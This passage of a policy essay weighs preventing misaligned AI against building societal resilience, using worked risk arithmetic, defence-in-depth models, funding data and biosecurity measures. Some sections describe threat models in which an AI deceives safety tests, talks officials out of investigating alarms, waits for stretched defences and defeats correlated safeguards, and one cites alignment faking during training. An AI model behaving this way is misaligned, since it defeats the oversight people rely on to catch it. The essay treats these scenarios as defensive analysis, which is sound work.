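If better defences can stop a capable AI, they reduce every danger on the list. If the AI can get around them, they still help against natural outbreaks and false alarms but do little about the AI. A short calculation shows how much the choice between prevention and resilience depends on this disagreement. The numbers are illustrative, not forecasts, and are round to keep the arithmetic simple.

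### The formula

For each initiator, take the chance that it acts during some period, say the next thirty years, and multiply it by the chance that society's defences then fail and a catastrophe follows. The total risk is the sum over all initiators:

risk = sum of (chance the initiator acts) × (chance defences fail if it does)

| Initiator (illustrative figures) | Chance it acts | Chance defences fail | Risk |
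|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 10% | 50% | 5 points |
| Other pandemic threats | 20% | 10% | 2 points |
| Other nuclear crises | 20% | 5% | 1 point |
| Total | | | 8 points |

A point is one percentage point of risk. The AI row covers every route an AI might use, so it includes the pathogen case and the false-warning case. The other two rows cover natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents, human attackers, faulty sensors and governments in a crisis.

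We can add the rows because they describe separate possible catastrophes. Within a row, the two factors multiply, so we can't divide the result into a share for each, as with other interacting causes. The total is strictly the expected number of catastrophes, but if the rows are independent, the chance of at least one is 7.8 per cent, which is close enough to 8 here.

### One measure at a time

Suppose a prevention programme halves the chance that a misaligned AI acts, from 10 to 5 per cent. This lowers the AI row by 2.5 points, from 5 to 2.5.

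A resilience programme instead halves the chance that defences fail in the other two rows, for example through faster detection of outbreaks and more time to check missile warnings. That saves 1 point on pandemics and 0.5 on nuclear crises, or 1.5 in all. It may also help against the AI:

- if the AI's chance of success falls from 50 to 25 per cent, the AI row shrinks by 2.5 points and resilience saves 4.0 in all;
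- if the AI usually finds another route and its chance of success falls only to 45 per cent, the AI row shrinks by 0.5 points and resilience saves 2.0 in all.

Resilience is the better choice in the first situation and prevention in the second, though the world starts with the same 8 points of risk in both. To find the break-even point, let *s* be the AI's chance of success after the resilience programme. The two programmes save the same amount when

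1.5 + 10 × (0.5 − *s*) = 2.5,

which gives *s* = 0.4. On these illustrative figures, resilience matches prevention if it lowers the AI's chance of success from 50 to 40 per cent.

### What moves the break-even point

The same equation works for other starting figures. Call the chance that a misaligned AI acts *c*, its present chance of success *f*, the fraction of *c* that prevention removes *a*, and the saving from resilience in the other rows *R*. The break-even point is then

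*s* = *f* × (1 − *a*) + *R*/*c*.

With *c* at 10 per cent, *f* and *a* at one half, and *R* at 1.5 points, this is 25 per cent plus 15 per cent, or 40 per cent as before. Changing one illustrative figure at a time has large effects on the result.

| Change (illustrative) | Break-even success rate for the AI |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| The chance that a misaligned AI acts is 20% | 32.5% |
| The chance that a misaligned AI acts is 6% | 50%, so resilience ties without affecting the AI at all |
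| Prevention removes 30% of the chance, not half | 50%, as above |
| An AI catastrophe counts as twice as bad as the others | 32.5% |

Someone who considers fragility the primary cause would get the same answer as someone who blames misaligned AI, if both entered the same figures. The AI row is the largest in every version of the table, but resilience can be the better choice because the size of a risk does not determine how much of it a programme can remove. A useful disagreement would be about *a*, which depends on whether developers and governments can stop dangerous systems, and *s*, which depends on how easily an AI changes routes and is the main point of disagreement between Kokotajlo and Buterin.

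### Why the savings do not add up

If a government pays for both programmes, the AI row becomes 5 per cent times the AI's new chance of success, and the other rows fall to a combined 1.5 points.

| AI's chance of success after resilience (illustrative) | Prevention alone saves | Resilience alone saves | Sum of the two | Both together save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.5 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 5.25 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
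| 45% | 2.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 4.25 |

Together, the two programmes reduce risk by less than the sum of their separate reductions, because prevention averts some attacks that better defences would have stopped anyway. This overlap equals the cut in the AI's chance of acting times the cut in its chance of success. When the chance of success falls to 25 per cent, the overlap is 5 per cent times 25 per cent, or 1.25 percentage points. When it falls only to 45 per cent, the overlap is 0.25 points. The overlap is therefore largest when both programmes work well against the same threat.

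The second programme saves less because it overlaps with the first, but the remaining saving may still justify its cost. In the 45 per cent case, resilience saves 2.0 points by itself and 1.75 if the government already has prevention. In the 25 per cent case, prevention saves 2.5 points by itself and 1.25 if the government already has resilience.

The economists Martin and Pindyck point out in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that very expensive programmes also compete for money. Paying to avert one catastrophe leaves people poorer, so each further sacrifice hurts more. In their example, two catastrophes would each halve future consumption. Society would give up at most 40 per cent of its consumption to avert one, but only 60 per cent to avert both. If each costs 35 per cent to avert, the best policy is to avert exactly one.

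Martin and Pindyck also argue against dealing with the most serious catastrophe first and then considering the rest. In one of their examples, the best policy averts two lesser catastrophes and accepts the worst, even though averting the worst would be worth the cost if it were the only threat. This effect is small for programmes that cost little relative to the economy, as work on AI safety and pandemic defence does today. It would matter more for a plan to rebuild the ventilation of every building or halt a large industry.

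### Costs and diminishing returns

The calculation so far assumes that the two programmes cost the same. Suppose, again for illustration, that prevention costs 5 units of money and so saves half a point per unit. If resilience costs 8 units, it must save 4.0 points to do as well, which means lowering the AI's chance of success to 25 per cent rather than 40. If it costs 4 units, it needs to save only 2.0 points, which it does by lowering that chance to 45 per cent. A modest difference in cost can therefore matter as much as the dispute about changing routes.

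Founders Pledge expects extra money to do more good if spent on resilience than on prevention. It argues that fewer donors fund resilience, so good opportunities remain, and that competition between companies and states will make prevention harder. It also thinks people can build resilience from existing crisis management, without the deep technical knowledge that full prevention requires. In one grant, it gave $156,770 to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, to study how the American government could detect and respond to threats from advanced AI.

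These are reasons to look for cheap opportunities in resilience, but they don't show how much risk those opportunities would remove. Donors may have neglected an area because its projects are weak. A grant of that size can pay for a study of emergency plans, but stockpiles and air filters for a whole country would cost far more.

Each extra unit of money also tends to achieve less than the last. Halving the AI's chance of acting from 10 to 5 per cent saves 2.5 points, but halving it again saves only 1.25. In the 45 per cent case, a government that has paid for one round of prevention would then do better with resilience, which saves 1.75. In the 25 per cent case, one round of resilience leaves 4 points of risk, and a second round that halved this would save 2.0, compared with 1.25 for prevention. The government should therefore stay with resilience unless the second round costs at least 60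 per cent more than prevention. The second round often would cost that much more, because the first tends to use up the cheapest measures.

### Defence in depth

Nuclear engineers call this way of combining protections defence in depth. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) describes it as a series of consecutive and independent levels of protection, all of which would have to fail before anyone came to harm.

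*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, applies the idea to human survival and distinguishes three layers of defence. Founders Pledge has adapted these layers to misaligned AI.

| Layer | Against extinction in general | Against misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Keeps a catastrophe from starting | Keeps a dangerous system from being deployed |
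| Response | Keeps a catastrophe from becoming global | Keeps a deployed system from gaining widespread power |
| Resilience | Keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone | Keeps a powerful system from destroying humanity's long-term potential |

"Resilience" is narrower here than in the worked calculation, where it covers everything that blocks or absorbs a shock. In this scheme, a vaccine that stops an outbreak from spreading counts as response, and a refuge for the last survivors counts as resilience.

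The chance that a threat causes extinction is the product of three numbers:

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*.

Here *c* is the chance that the threat gets past prevention, *g* the chance that it then gets past response, and *e* the chance that it then gets past resilience. Halving any of the three halves *p*, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise comparing how many times the same money could halve each one. Equal cuts in percentage points can reduce *p* by different amounts. For example, if *c* is 10 per cent, *g* 50 per cent and *e* 10 per cent, then *p* is 0.5 per cent. Taking 5 percentage points off *c* reduces *p* to 0.25 per cent, but taking 5 off *g* reduces it only to 0.45 per cent.

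Some layers are almost useless against some threats. Once a large asteroid has hit the Earth, almost nothing can keep the disaster from becoming global, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spending on all three layers when each has a fair chance of working and the budget is large.

Splitting money between two layers makes sense when each extra unit spent on a layer cuts the remaining risk by a smaller proportion than the last. Suppose, again for illustration, that a government has four units to spend and that, in either layer, the first unit multiplies the chance of failure by 0.5, the second by 0.7, the third by 0.8 and the fourth by 0.9. Spending all four on one layer leaves about 25 per cent of the original risk, while spending two on each leaves about 12 per cent. If every unit halved the chance of failure,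 any split would leave about 6 per cent. A government with only one unit should spend it on the layer where it reduces risk most.

The last layer also changes the comparison between initiators. Suppose an AI catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, because the AI might pursue survivors, and other catastrophes each have a 1 per cent chance. The extinction risks for the rows of the original table are then 0.5, 0.02 and 0.01 points. The two non-AI rows now add almost nothing to the benefit of resilience, and the break-even point falls from 40 to 26.5 per cent. Defences would have to nearly halve the AI's chance of success to match prevention. People whose priority is avoiding extinction may therefore choose differently from people who want to avoid billions of deaths, even if they agree on the evidence.

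### One AI against several layers

Multiplying the layers' chances of failure is safe only if each figure is the layer's failure rate against threats that have already got past the earlier layers. It is easy to use each layer's average failure rate instead. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how large the resulting error can be. Ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time all fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail in the same circumstances, they all fail together 10% of the time, and nine of the ten add no protection.

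In 2011 a tsunami flooded most of the emergency generators at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station, so having several generators gave little protection. A capable AI could similarly defeat several safeguards. An AI good at deception might pass its developer's safety tests, talk an official out of investigating an alarm, and later persuade survivors to reveal where others are hiding. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use "agency risk" for threats in which someone deliberately tries to reach everybody, and note that such an actor can anticipate survival plans. A virus cannot do this, so a refuge that works against a virus may fail against an AI.

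Suppose three layers each fail against 10 per cent of misaligned AIs. If the failures were independent, 0.1 per cent of the AIs would get past all three. Now suppose the failures are partly correlated, because 5 per cent of the AIs are capable enough to beat every layer, while the rest beat each layer independently about 5.3 per cent of the time. Each layer still fails against 10 per cent of AIs on average, so its record looks the same, but about 5 per cent of AIs now get past all three, fifty times as many as before.

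Half of the AIs that get past the first layer are of the more capable kind, so the second layer fails against about 53 per cent of those that reach it. A fourth layer of the same type would barely help, but a cruder one that stopped even the most capable AIs half the time would cut the overall failure rate to about 2.5 per cent. This is why Dung and Mai often favour a less reliable safeguard that fails for different reasons over a more reliable one that has the same weaknesses as the others.

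Dung and Mai checked seven techniques for aligning AI against seven conditions that might defeat them. The cheap techniques that fit easily into current training methods shared almost all their weaknesses. For example, a model that pretended to be aligned from early in training could undermine several of them. The techniques that avoided most of these weaknesses were expensive or produced less capable systems, so companies have little incentive to use them. The comparison rests on theoretical argument, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory.

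Experiments with software provide more direct evidence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a test by Knight and Leveson in which programmers independently wrote versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. A later study of twelve AI models and 224 programming problems found the same pattern. Taking a majority vote among five models' programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

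The paper also reports that as models become more capable, their errors become more alike, and that a model judging other models favours those similar to itself. If a government uses related models to test new systems, watch for outbreaks and repair software, one blind spot could weaken all three defences. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in faced a similar problem when they relied on one of the models under investigation to read the records.

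Nuclear engineers can estimate how often a pump or generator fails. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) warns that the failure rates of AI safeguards are harder to assess, and that AI systems can fail in more varied ways than reactors. Any precise estimate of the combined failure rate of several AI safeguards is therefore doubtful, especially if it comes from multiplying small probabilities.

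### When one factor changes the other

The two factors in the calculation can also affect each other. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) criticises a similar formula that American officials used to assess terrorism risk, partly because it ignores correlations between its terms.

In the illustrative table, the AI's 50 per cent chance of success could be the average of two equally likely kinds of system, weak ones that succeed 20 per cent of the time and strong ones that succeed 80 per cent of the time. If prevention halves the chance that an AI acts to 5 per cent by stopping only the weak systems, the remaining risk is 5 per cent times 80 per cent, or 4 percentage points, and prevention saves 1 point instead of 2.5. If it stops only the strong systems, it saves 4 points. A safety test that catches weak systems but misses strong ones therefore reduces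 risk by a much smaller proportion than the proportion of systems it catches.

Resilience can also change the chance that an AI acts. If cutting its chance of success to 25 per cent deterred a fifth of misaligned AIs from trying, the AI row would fall to 2 points rather than 2.5. An AI's patience, however, would raise the risk. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, observe that an attacker who can wait will strike when the chance of success is high. An AI might hold back until a war or a natural pandemic had stretched the defences, in which case an average taken over quieter years would understate its chance of success.

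Brown and Cox show that whether to spread defences against such an attacker depends on what the attacker can learn before striking. In their example, an attacker can try plan A, which has a 30 per cent chance of working, or plan B, which has a 60 per cent chance. Either would kill a million people if it worked. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both plans to 200,000. Plan B looks like the attacker's obvious choice, so the defender might guard only against that.

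But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't, guarding only against B saves 540,000 lives on average, while dividing the effort saves 576,000. Concentrating on B is still the better choice if the attacker can learn little in advance. A defender facing an AI would have to guess how much it could find out, which might be a great deal if the AI can read stolen plans or probe networks unnoticed.

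## Published estimates of which work is worth more

Two published models compare preparing for disasters with AI safety, using estimates rather than the invented figures in the worked calculation. In both, the next dollar is better spent on preparation. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) covers the loss of the power supply to a solar storm, a cyberattack or high-altitude nuclear explosions. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (2022), by the same four researchers, covers nuclear winter and the foods that people could still produce under darkened skies, such as mushrooms, seaweed, sugar made from plant fibre, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas.

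Neither programme relies on large stockpiles. Storing five to ten years of food for everyone would be very expensive, so the money for resilient foods would pay for research, development and planning. For a world without electricity, the researchers proposed spending about $5 million on ten shortwave radio stations and 4,000 receivers, so that people could get instructions on tasks such as treating water and making hand tools. Protecting the world's grids against solar storms and nuclear pulses would cost around $100 billion.

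### How the models work

Each model estimates how much of humanity's long-term potential a dollar would save. A nuclear war could reduce that potential by causing extinction or a permanent collapse, or by leaving survivors with worse values. As in the illustrative risk table, each model multiplies four main factors: the yearly chance of the catastrophe, the number of years preparation stays useful, the share of potential the catastrophe would destroy, and the share of that loss preparation would prevent. It then divides the result by the cost to get the value per dollar.

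Because these numbers are so uncertain, the researchers used a Monte Carlo simulation. They gave each input a range, then drew a value from each range and calculated the result 32,000 times. Their "confidence" that preparation is a better use of money than AI safety is the share of runs in which it came out ahead.

Each paper has two sets of inputs. Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, supplied one. The other combines Denkenberger's estimates with a second source, which is a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes in the paper on foods and a 2018 poll of an effective altruism conference audience in the paper on lost industry.

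| Average input | Foods, survey | Foods, Sandberg | Industry, poll | Industry, Sandberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of the catastrophe | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Long-term potential lost | 42% | 7% | 16% | 7% |
| Share of that loss prevented | 30% | 20% | 40% | 3% |
| Cost of the programme | $80m | $40m | $30m | $50m |
| Years for which it stays useful | 20 | 75 | 25 | 20 |
| Benefit lost to moral hazard | 4% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |

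The catastrophe in the table for foods is a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia. The survey model includes only wars that begin when one side wrongly believes it is under attack. Both papers also include smaller shocks, such as a sudden 10 per cent fall in world food production.

Moral hazard is the possibility that a backup plan makes people less careful. Governments that expected their citizens to survive a nuclear winter might keep larger arsenals. Denkenberger and colleagues estimated this effect from the Cold War. Research on nuclear winter raised the expected death toll about tenfold, yet arsenals shrank by only about 20 per cent, which reduced the potential damage by perhaps 10 per cent. If governments respond so weakly to a much worse outcome, a food plan should lose only about 1 per cent of its benefit to moral hazard. The researchers assumed no average effect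 for plans to cope with lost industry, because governments might neglect their grids but terrorists might also give up on an attack from which civilisation could recover.

The 2022 paper's estimate for AI starts with a chance of a little over 5 per cent that AI destroys humanity's potential. The paper assumes that about 500 people will be working on AI safety by the time dangerous systems arrive, and that doubling their work would avert 3 per cent of the bad outcomes. It also assumes that each new researcher costs $6 million over a career and brings others into the field, adding 2.3 researchers in total.

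One run uses Sandberg's averages. It assumes a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of war over 75 years, a 7 per cent loss of humanity's potential if war occurs, and 20 per cent mitigation of that loss. Spending $40 million on foods then saves about 0.5 percentage points of humanity's potential. One AI researcher averts about 0.02 per cent of the danger from AI after allowing for recruits, which saves 0.001 points for $6 million. Per dollar, foods save roughly 80 times as much in this run, but other runs give very different results.

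### The next dollar and the last

Both papers assume that each doubling of total spending brings the same extra benefit, so the value of one more dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent. Resilient foods had received under $1 million when the researchers wrote, so the next dollar, which they call "the margin now", was worth about 100 times as much as the 100 millionth. Preparation for a loss of industry had received under $100,000. The last dollar considered for that work is the 30 millionth with the poll's inputs and the 50 millionth with Sandberg's. Both papers compare each of these dollars with an extra dollar for AI safety after that field has received $3 billion.

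Each cell below gives the confidence that preparation is the better buy, followed by its average value as a multiple of AI safety's.

| Money spent on preparation | Foods, survey | Foods, Sandberg | Industry, poll | Industry, Sandberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The margin now | 98%, 400 | 99%, 100 | over 99%, 5,000 | 99%, 20 |
| Average over the programme | 92%, 20 | 97%, 10 | 95%, 100 | 76%, 0.2 |
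| The last dollar | 84%, 6 | 93%, 4 | 88%, 20 | 50%, 0.05 |

The abstract of the foods preprint gives slightly higher confidence, but these are the published results.

The last column shows why the confidence figures can mislead. Averaged over Sandberg's whole $50 million programme for lost industry, preparation beats AI safety in 76 per cent of the runs, yet AI safety is worth five times as much on average, because it usually does a little worse and occasionally does enormously better. For the last dollar, each comes out ahead equally often, but AI safety is worth 20 times as much on average. A donor who wants the greatest expected benefit should go by the averages, and on these inputs should stop funding preparation well before the programme is complete.

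### How far to trust the results

Three of the four researchers are associated with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that works on both kinds of preparation and could gain from a favourable result. Two have also published on AI safety. ALLFED sent the foods survey to 32 researchers and received eight answers, two of them from the paper's own authors. Four of the eight came from people affiliated with ALLFED. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that this probably made resilient foods look better.

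The survey's answers are also hard to reconcile with the figures on the AI side. On average, respondents thought that a sudden 10 per cent fall in food production would destroy 13 per cent of humanity's potential. The survey's examples of such a shock included an eruption like the one that caused the "year without a summer" in 1816, from which the world recovered. In the model, a shock of this kind has a 3 per cent chance of happening each year. Together with nuclear war, these shocks would destroy about 0.6 per cent of humanity's potential every year, or nearly half of it over a century. Yet the figures on the AI side assume an average existential risk from *all* causes of 16 per cent over the next century. Lost potential is a broader measure than existential risk, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Sandberg's inputs avoid this problem because he thought a 10 per cent fall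 in food production would destroy only 0.03 per cent of humanity's potential.

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, asked three specialists to assess *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*. Bates, Hanea and Janzwood (2023) gave it overall ratings of 40, 80 and 65 out of 100. Janzwood, a political scientist and a friend of Sandberg, thought the disclosure of the ALLFED connection was sufficient, because people who know a subject well enough to analyse it often have a stake in it.

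Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst, was the most critical. He thought the paper alone was too weak to justify moving money from AI safety to resilient foods. He found it implausible that $86 million could remove about 40 per cent of the impact of a nuclear war, since governments would also have to spread the knowledge, find raw materials and keep distribution working. He also doubted the assumption about doubling, because if the money mainly pays for an invention, it achieves nothing until the invention is finished. Comparing foods only with AI safety could also make a mediocre food programme look excellent if the AI estimate were too low.

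In their reply, Denkenberger and colleagues agreed that their cost estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it. They defended their high estimate of the value of early spending by arguing that initial research is cheap and improves the chance of success. They also said they chose AI safety as a familiar benchmark to encourage investment in resilient foods, not to move money away from AI.

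The researchers tested their result by setting inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges. For additional spending on foods now, AI safety became more cost-effective only after three such changes in the survey model and five in Sandberg's. Bates objected that the true values might lie outside the ranges. *Speedrun*, a short evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum, is one of a few outside estimates and supports his caution. It puts the cost of reducing existential risk by 0.01 percentage points through food pilots at about $260 million, with a range from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. In their reply, Denkenberger and colleagues gave a figure equivalent to about $2 million. The middle of their range for AI safety is roughly $220 million, so on *Speedrun*'s estimate the two kinds of work would be about equally cost-effective.

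### Two risks in separate worlds

Both sides of the foods model treat nuclear war and AI catastrophe as if they could not both happen. Hanea, who specialises in risk analysis, asked whether a hidden factor might influence both. The researchers replied that there were many. For example, militaries might put AI into nuclear command systems, and a war might destroy the factories that make AI chips.

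The false-warning case shows two benefits that the model omits. If a misaligned AI started a nuclear war, resilient foods would save many of the people who would otherwise starve, but the model doesn't count this as reducing the harm from AI. It also doesn't count preventing that war as a benefit of AI safety. These omissions bias the comparison in opposite directions, and nobody has calculated which is larger.

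The 2021 paper also mentions that governments might deliberately shut off the world's electricity to stop a rogue AI, and that people who had prepared to live without power would be more likely to survive the outage.

### How the AI inputs have aged

When Denkenberger and colleagues wrote the foods paper, they estimated that about $10 million a year was spent on AI safety. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), published by Manifund, an online platform for charitable grants, lists funders who gave about $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. The 2026 total includes $1 billion that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, has allocated to catastrophic risks in general, and some grants may be counted twice. The other funders expect to give about $850 million. The model's $6 million per researcher is about $200,000 a year over a 30-year career. At that rate, $850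 million a year could support more than 4,000 researchers, compared with the 90 to 1,000 that the model assumed, although grants also pay for much else.

More money for AI safety makes the next dollar less valuable. Assuming each doubling of funding adds the same value, an extra dollar is worth a tenth as much if the field eventually receives $30 billion rather than $3 billion. A larger total therefore favours preparation.

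The expected arrival of very capable AI has the opposite effect. The researchers noted that such a system would either destroy humanity or provide much better ways to survive a failed harvest, so resilient foods would lose their value in both cases. If it arrived in ten years, Sandberg's 75 years of usefulness would shrink to ten, and foods would lose their four-to-one advantage for the last dollar. With the survey's average of 20 years, the benefit would fall by half. Both changes are large and partly cancel out, so the published confidence figures are not a sound basis for a decision in 2026 unless the models are run again.

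### Where the money goes

*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) breaks down about $34 million in grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes money from the technology investor Jaan Tallinn. About $29.4 million went to AI, $2.6 million to biosecurity and $0.16 million to other catastrophic risks. The analyst who compiled the figures had the impression that work on nuclear war and general disaster preparedness used to receive a larger share.

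These figures support Founders Pledge's argument that donors neglect resilience, but they do not show that society as a whole neglects pandemics and nuclear war. In the 2021 paper, Denkenberger and colleagues wrote that biosecurity received more money overall than AI safety, and that governments and others spent billions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war. The neglected work is planning how to keep survivors alive after prevention has failed, which few people fund.

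Funding for AI safety is also becoming harder to separate from funding for resilience. According to Manifund, the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, expects to give about $250 million in 2026. Its priorities include defences against biological attacks and cyberattacks, which count as resilience even though they appear in a list of AI safety funding. By 1 November it had not published a list of its grants, so outsiders could not tell how much would go to each priority.

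Founders Pledge also argues that general defences are a good choice when people cannot predict how AI will develop, though this argument is weaker for an AI that can switch to another way of causing harm.

### What 272 experts thought

The largest recent survey of AI experts on these questions is a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then change their answers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, in three rounds in late 2025 (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The experts estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030, first if companies and governments carried on as they were, and then if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce it.

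| Type of AI risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. A single severe hurricane can cause $100 billion in damage, so these percentages are a poor guide to the chance of billions of deaths. The categories also overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from both misuse and misalignment, so it is hard to tell from the table whether a human or an AI would start the disaster.

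The study cannot settle the choice between prevention and resilience. Saeri and colleagues compared AI risks only with each other, not with natural pandemics or nuclear wars that begin without AI. They did not ask what the pragmatic efforts would cost. They also did not define those efforts, so some experts may have imagined better emergency planning as well as safer AI.

The answers do bear on one important input in the foods model, the benefit of more work on AI safety. The experts thought that a serious effort by companies and governments would roughly halve the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment within five years, whereas Denkenberger and colleagues assumed that doubling all work on AI safety would avert 3 per cent of the bad outcomes. The two figures describe different things, because the experts' figure includes action by governments, which can impose rules that research cannot.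 But a donor who made such rules even slightly more likely might achieve far more than the donor in the model, who can only pay for another researcher.

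## Measures that reduce both dangers, and where the aims conflict

Society can interrupt the harm from AI at several points, and Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, sort measures by where they act. They describe a chain of five steps. Someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a dangerous way, that use does some initial harm, and the harm leads to wider damage. Safety training and limits on access act on the first two steps. Measures at the other three are adaptation, because they change society and leave the AI as it is. For a cyberattack on a power grid, the three kinds of adaptation might look like this:

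- Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive. Governments could agree to track down and prosecute attackers in each other's countries.
- Defence reduces the initial harm if someone attacks anyway. Grid operators could use AI to find and repair flaws in their software.
- Remedy limits the damage after an attack has worked. Hospitals could install backup power.

*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay explaining the framework to a wider audience, compares adapting to AI with improving road safety. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks to seat belts, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving. But car makers and governments had decades of accidents to learn from, and Bernardi and colleagues warn that some harm from AI could become permanent before society adapts.

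The framework also fits misuse by people better than a misaligned AI. If AI systems are making important decisions badly, the suggested remedy is for government agencies to remove them from critical roles, much as competition authorities can overrule a company. This assumes the agencies still have the power to do so. They would not after a successful AI takeover, so the earlier steps matter much more against a misaligned AI.

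### Measuring how ready a country is

Gandhi and colleagues designed their framework to show where a country needs to adapt. Besides vulnerability and coping capacity, it measures adaptive capacity, which covers longer-term steps such as training cybersecurity workers.

They tried it on Australia with public data. The exercise pointed to gaps in medical stockpiles, in the screening of biological and chemical purchases, and in government cybersecurity. They did not attempt an overall score, and found it hard to judge whether Australia was ready because nobody has defined "ready". Many of their sources were international rankings, which show only whether a country does better than others. One of these, the Global Health Security Index, ranked the United States first in 2019, shortly before COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans.

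The framework covers only cyber, chemical and biological risks. Gandhi and colleagues considered adding loss of control over AI, but found that researchers had not yet defined it well enough to measure how well a society could deal with it.

### Screening DNA orders

Biologists routinely order synthetic DNA from specialised companies or make it on benchtop machines. Screening means the supplier checks the customer's identity and compares the order with a list of dangerous sequences. It can stop anyone who needs to buy dangerous DNA, including a misaligned AI that works through human helpers. It does not address natural outbreaks or laboratory leaks.

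On 5 November 2026 the White House made screening of DNA orders compulsory for some buyers. Laboratories with federal life-science funding will have to use certified suppliers, which must check customers, screen orders with government-tested software and report suspicious ones. The rules take full effect in October 2027, and a laboratory that breaks them could lose federal funding for up to five years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's post *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that privately funded laboratories and individuals are exempt. It urges Congress to combine two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers every supplier. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter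 in June asking for a law requiring screening.

Specialists quoted in a Chinese news report, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), welcomed the new US rules on synthetic DNA but saw other weaknesses. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules do not cover machines already in laboratories. She called screening one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, whether the next pandemic is natural or man-made.

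Although the policy applies only in the United States, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening even without a treaty, to sell to American customers.

Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds this work, expects screening to have gaps. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) gives its targets for 2030: more than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Sentinel Bio accepts that advances in AI and biology could make screening less reliable than it had hoped, and says it would then give screening lower priority.

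AI developers can help suppliers directly. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a Google DeepMind prototype that puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. Suppliers could use the mark to learn where a design came from, but only if the developer of the design tool had adopted it.

### Detecting an outbreak early

Most medical tests look for one known disease. Sequencing reads whatever genetic material a sample contains, so it can reveal an unfamiliar pathogen before doctors know what to test for.

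In *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) estimated for RAND what the United States would need against a disease that infects much of the population before anyone looks ill. Their example system reads 145 billion short stretches of genetic code a day from wastewater at ten international airports, and 16 million longer stretches from the nasal swabs of 10,000 volunteers.

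*The four pillars*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets such systems the target of recognising any new pathogen at least a month before it has infected most of the world. If infections double every three days, they grow about a thousandfold in 30 days, so the system must raise the alarm when roughly 0.1 per cent of people have been infected. Spotting the pathogen at 0.01 per cent would gain another ten days. The proposal estimates that a first version would cost less than about $100 million a year and could be working by the end of 2027.

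Governments are still some way from achieving this. Graham (2026) reports in *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say* that emerging technologies are forcing the US Department of Homeland Security to rethink how it detects biological agents. But ordinary disease reporting can be fast. According to Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter, Uganda detected an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of Ebola, in six days and notified the authorities within a day. That virus makes people severely ill, so the case is weak evidence about finding an infection without symptoms.

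### Cleaner air and better masks

Buterin's estimate of how far society could slow an airborne disease relied heavily on clean air. One way to clean air is with far-UVC, a short-wavelength ultraviolet light that quickly disables bacteria and viruses. SecureBio's *Physical Defenses* says that far-UVC lamps on walls and ceilings can do this without significant health risks to people in the room and without any effort from them. SecureBio is not a neutral judge, because it has helped develop the technology.

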